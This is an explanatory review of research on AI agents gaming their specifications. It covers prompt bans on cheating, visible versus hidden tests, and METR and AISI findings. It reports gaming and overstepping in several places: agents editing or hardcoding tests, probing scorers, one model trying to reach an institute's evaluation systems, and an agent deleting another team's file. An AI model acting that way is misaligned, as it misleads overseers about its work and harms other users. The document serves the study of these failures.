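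Even a general ban that names no particular shortcut seems to help. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text versions of puzzles such as Wordle and automatically recorded whether a model used them. Some prompts gave only the rules of the game, some told the model to follow the rules, and some explicitly banned hacking and unintended behaviour. The hacking rate fell at each step in all five models, although the explicit ban did not eliminate hacking. Pressure to win mattered much less, and even telling a model that its existence depended on winning had only a marginal effect.

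### Shortcuts that nobody listed

A user can ban a shortcut only after thinking of it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that they wrote each ban knowing exactly which exploit they would measure, and they expect such bans to be less effective in real use, where nobody knows every possible exploit.

Suppose the bans on a panel cover half of a model's gaming and reduce that half by three-quarters, about the same reduction as Kouremetis and colleagues' detailed ban achieved. Total gaming then falls by only about 38%, and by less if the model switches to shortcuts that the panel doesn't ban.

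Whether models do switch shortcuts is harder to establish. Kouremetis and colleagues report that under the detailed ban, the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system, which they interpret as a sign that prompts redirect cheating. But the ban covered both kinds, and the mix would also change if the ban reduced web searches more than probing. They checked only for these two kinds, so they could have missed a switch to a shortcut the ban didn't cover. A direct test would ban some shortcuts, leave others unmentioned and count how often models used each.

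Zhong and colleagues come closer to such a test because they removed one shortcut entirely. All of their prompts for the short problems banned editing the tests. On the larger projects, the Claude models cheated mostly by editing tests anyway, whereas GPT-5 and o3 also found several ways to write code that passed without solving the problem. Blocking a shortcut helps most with a model that depends on it. Making the tests read-only was particularly effective against Opus 4.1, but models that used other methods could still use them.

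A model's avoidance of one shortcut is also weak evidence that it will avoid others. In Roth and colleagues' wider comparison of 12 models, GPT-5.4 mini never opened a file that held the answer, but it exploited planted bugs in 40% of its runs. GLM-5.1 opened the answer file in 10% of runs and read its opponent's private instructions in 60%. These rates are imprecise because some come from only 25 runs, and a weaker model may trigger a bug by accident. Still, a company that tested its panel against a single shortcut and found no cheating would have little evidence that the panel prevents other kinds.

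A ban on cheating may even prompt a model to try it. Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat on seven of the 23 security puzzles with no instruction about cheating, on 16 with the short ban, and on none with the detailed ban. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Kouremetis (2026) counts four models in which a ban backfired, but in the paper's overall figures only Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat more often with a ban than without one. Its increase under the short ban is the most extreme of 21 comparisons, so chance may explain part of it.

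### A visible score beside a written description

Many panels combine fields that software can check, such as a maximum price, with a notes box that it can't check. Programmers who use coding agents similarly supply a written description along with automatic tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement with 30 programming tasks, from a small parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel.

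Each agent received a written specification and tests it could run as it worked. The specification required the program's features to work together, but these visible tests checked them one at a time. Hidden tests checked the features in combination. In the database task, for example, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in a single query.

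The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though program size leaves most of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.21).

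The gap also includes honest failures. Suppose an agent builds every feature as well as it can and pays no special attention to the visible tests. Each feature works alone, but any two work together only 80% of the time. A hidden test that combines three features involves three pairs, so if the pairs are independent, the program passes it about 0.8³ = 51% of the time. This produces a gap of 49 points without any gaming, and a larger program has more combinations that can fail.

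Two of Zhao and colleagues' own findings suggest that much of the gap comes from models trying and failing to do the task, rather than gaming it. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the problem were a lack of skill. The researchers also inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare, and that features failing to work together were far more common.

In one of the rare exploits, an agent first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a program that only stored the expected results of the visible tests, and this passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the fake because it favoured whatever scored highest on the visible tests. Someone who asks an agent for several drafts and keeps the one with the best score could make the same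 mistake.

SpecBench does not give any agents the written specification alone, so it cannot measure how much the visible tests distort their work. Its closest experiment adds visible tests that combine features. The gap then fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Adding the missing items to the score therefore does not guarantee that the agent will handle them.

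In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, and successful cheating almost disappeared. This is partly for a trivial reason, since an agent can't aim for the wrong answer that a hidden test expects. Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. In another comparison, letting an agent see its failed tests and try again raised the honest pass rate from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%, averaged over the models. This gives some support to the idea that a score influences an agent's behavior, but the effect looks modest.

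METR found a much larger difference between two collections of tasks. An early version of o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on one collection and about 30% on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. But the tasks in that second collection were also harder, and the software around the model differed. Roth and colleagues found that models generally hacked more as a game became harder, so difficulty could account for some of the difference.

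Hiding a score also works only if the agent can't get at it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which made it impossible to solve. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how a model taking the test ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed because the institute had secured those systems.

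### When the model already knows the aim

o3 could often state that its plan went against the user's intention, so METR tried making that intention explicit in advance. It added different instructions to one task and ran the model 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and the model still planned to game the task in most runs. When METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 gamed it in 14 of 20 attempts.

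With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for that last rate is about 48% to 85%, so METR could have missed a moderate effect of the wording. But *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 often gamed tasks after an instruction not to, and that it gamed them far more than the four other models tested. METR also paid people according to their scores on its tasks, which gave them a reason to cheat, but it knows of only one person who gamed a task the way the models did.

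These results match the prediction that clearer input helps little when the model knows the aim, but later results fit it less well. GPT-5 cheated on most of the short ImpossibleBench problems even when the prompt told it to follow the description and did not ask it to pass the tests. It could probably work out that nobody wanted code tailored to a faulty test, yet stricter wording almost stopped the cheating. Roth and colleagues likewise found that models sometimes acknowledged a game's rules in their reasoning before breaking them, yet explicit bans still lowered their hacking rates.

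The prediction assumes that an instruction only gives a model information, but an instruction can also change how much weight the model gives to something it already knows. In Wang and Huang's model of an agent under incomplete evaluation, this would mean lowering λ, the influence of the score, without adding to the agent's knowledge of the aim. If so, a panel containing a firm rule could help even when the rule is obvious, but the effect would depend on how the particular AI model was trained to treat rules.

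It is also hard to tell how often models know they are cheating. Every model that AISI tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations attempted it in some runs. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood what the rules permitted, and clearer rules could help in those cases.

In other cases the model had clearly considered the rule. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. AISI can't tell how common these cases are from the models' written reasoning alone, because that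 reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

#### Stating the goal of a simple game

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether a missing goal explains poor behaviour in text versions of older reinforcement-learning environments. In one of these, Boat Race, an agent gets a visible reward for stepping onto arrow tiles around a track, and a hidden score measures its progress around the track. The usual prompt gave the model the map and the possible moves but no goal. In one variation, the researchers told the model to complete laps.

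| Model | Goal in the prompt | Hidden score | Visible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | −9.06 | −19.94 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Yes | 21.96 | 6.82 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 48.42 | 24.07 |

The Thinking model reasons at length before it acts, and it apparently worked out the goal from the map. Because it outscored a model that had been given the goal, Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the gap is not mainly due to specification. Yet stating the goal closed 54% of the gap between the two models' hidden scores, which is a large improvement for a small addition to the prompt.

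In the Instruct model's first result, the visible reward was even worse than the hidden score. The model was failing at the game by both measures, so this wasn't specification gaming in the usual sense either. The comparison supports the unsurprising conclusion that stating a goal clearly helps a model that hasn't understood it, but offers little evidence about a model that understands the goal and pursues the visible reward anyway.

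In another of their games, the hidden score rewarded an agent for not resisting shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect. The score alone would have wrongly suggested that the model respected the off-switch.

### How training changes the response

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also examined whether the way developers train models causes gaming. They compared four pairs of openly available models. The later model in each pair had gone through extra reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and it gamed its specifications more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would take a rate from 10% to 27%.

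The rate roughly quadrupled on average in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. Developers had trained all of these models on maths and coding problems with answers that software could check. The models may have learned to game such checks, or they may just have become more capable. Some earlier models had trouble getting far enough in settings such as data entry to game anything.

Çağatan and Zhao saw a gap between visible and hidden scores develop during training. They took smaller Qwen models that had done badly on both scores in Boat Race and trained them on the visible reward alone. Two of the larger models in this group reached a visible reward of about 22, while their hidden scores ended near zero. They had learned to move back and forth over a single arrow tile, much as the CoastRunners boat had circled the same green blocks. In a different game, a prompt that encouraged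 exploration delayed a similar outcome but didn't prevent it.

Developers can also train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge uses to score the model's work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues mention detailed rubrics among the existing measures against reward hacking in training. A rubric resembles a structured panel for the developer's aims. It should help with the criteria it lists, but the theory gives no reason to expect good results on anything it omits unless the judge also considers the work as a whole. The experiments with bans and exits can't show whether this is true of rubrics, because they changed the text given to an already trained model, not what the model had learned to optimise.

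METR describes a related danger in training a model against a monitor that detects cheating. Lowering the reward whenever the monitor catches cheating discourages the kinds it can detect, but the model still earns reward for any cheating the monitor misses. OpenAI has found that such training can lead models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. METR would prefer developers to use the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and then fix them, which changes the specification itself.

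#### Current models

Most of these experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, so their absolute rates are out of date. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

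The figures in the table come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
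| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, while the detailed ban tested by Kouremetis and colleagues cut the average rate of attempted cheating about fourfold. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the choice of model may well matter more than the wording of the instruction. The three Gemini models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its rate.

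A model with a low average can still have a serious weakness. One that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that models in their own experiments occasionally remarked on being tested, and point out that a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.
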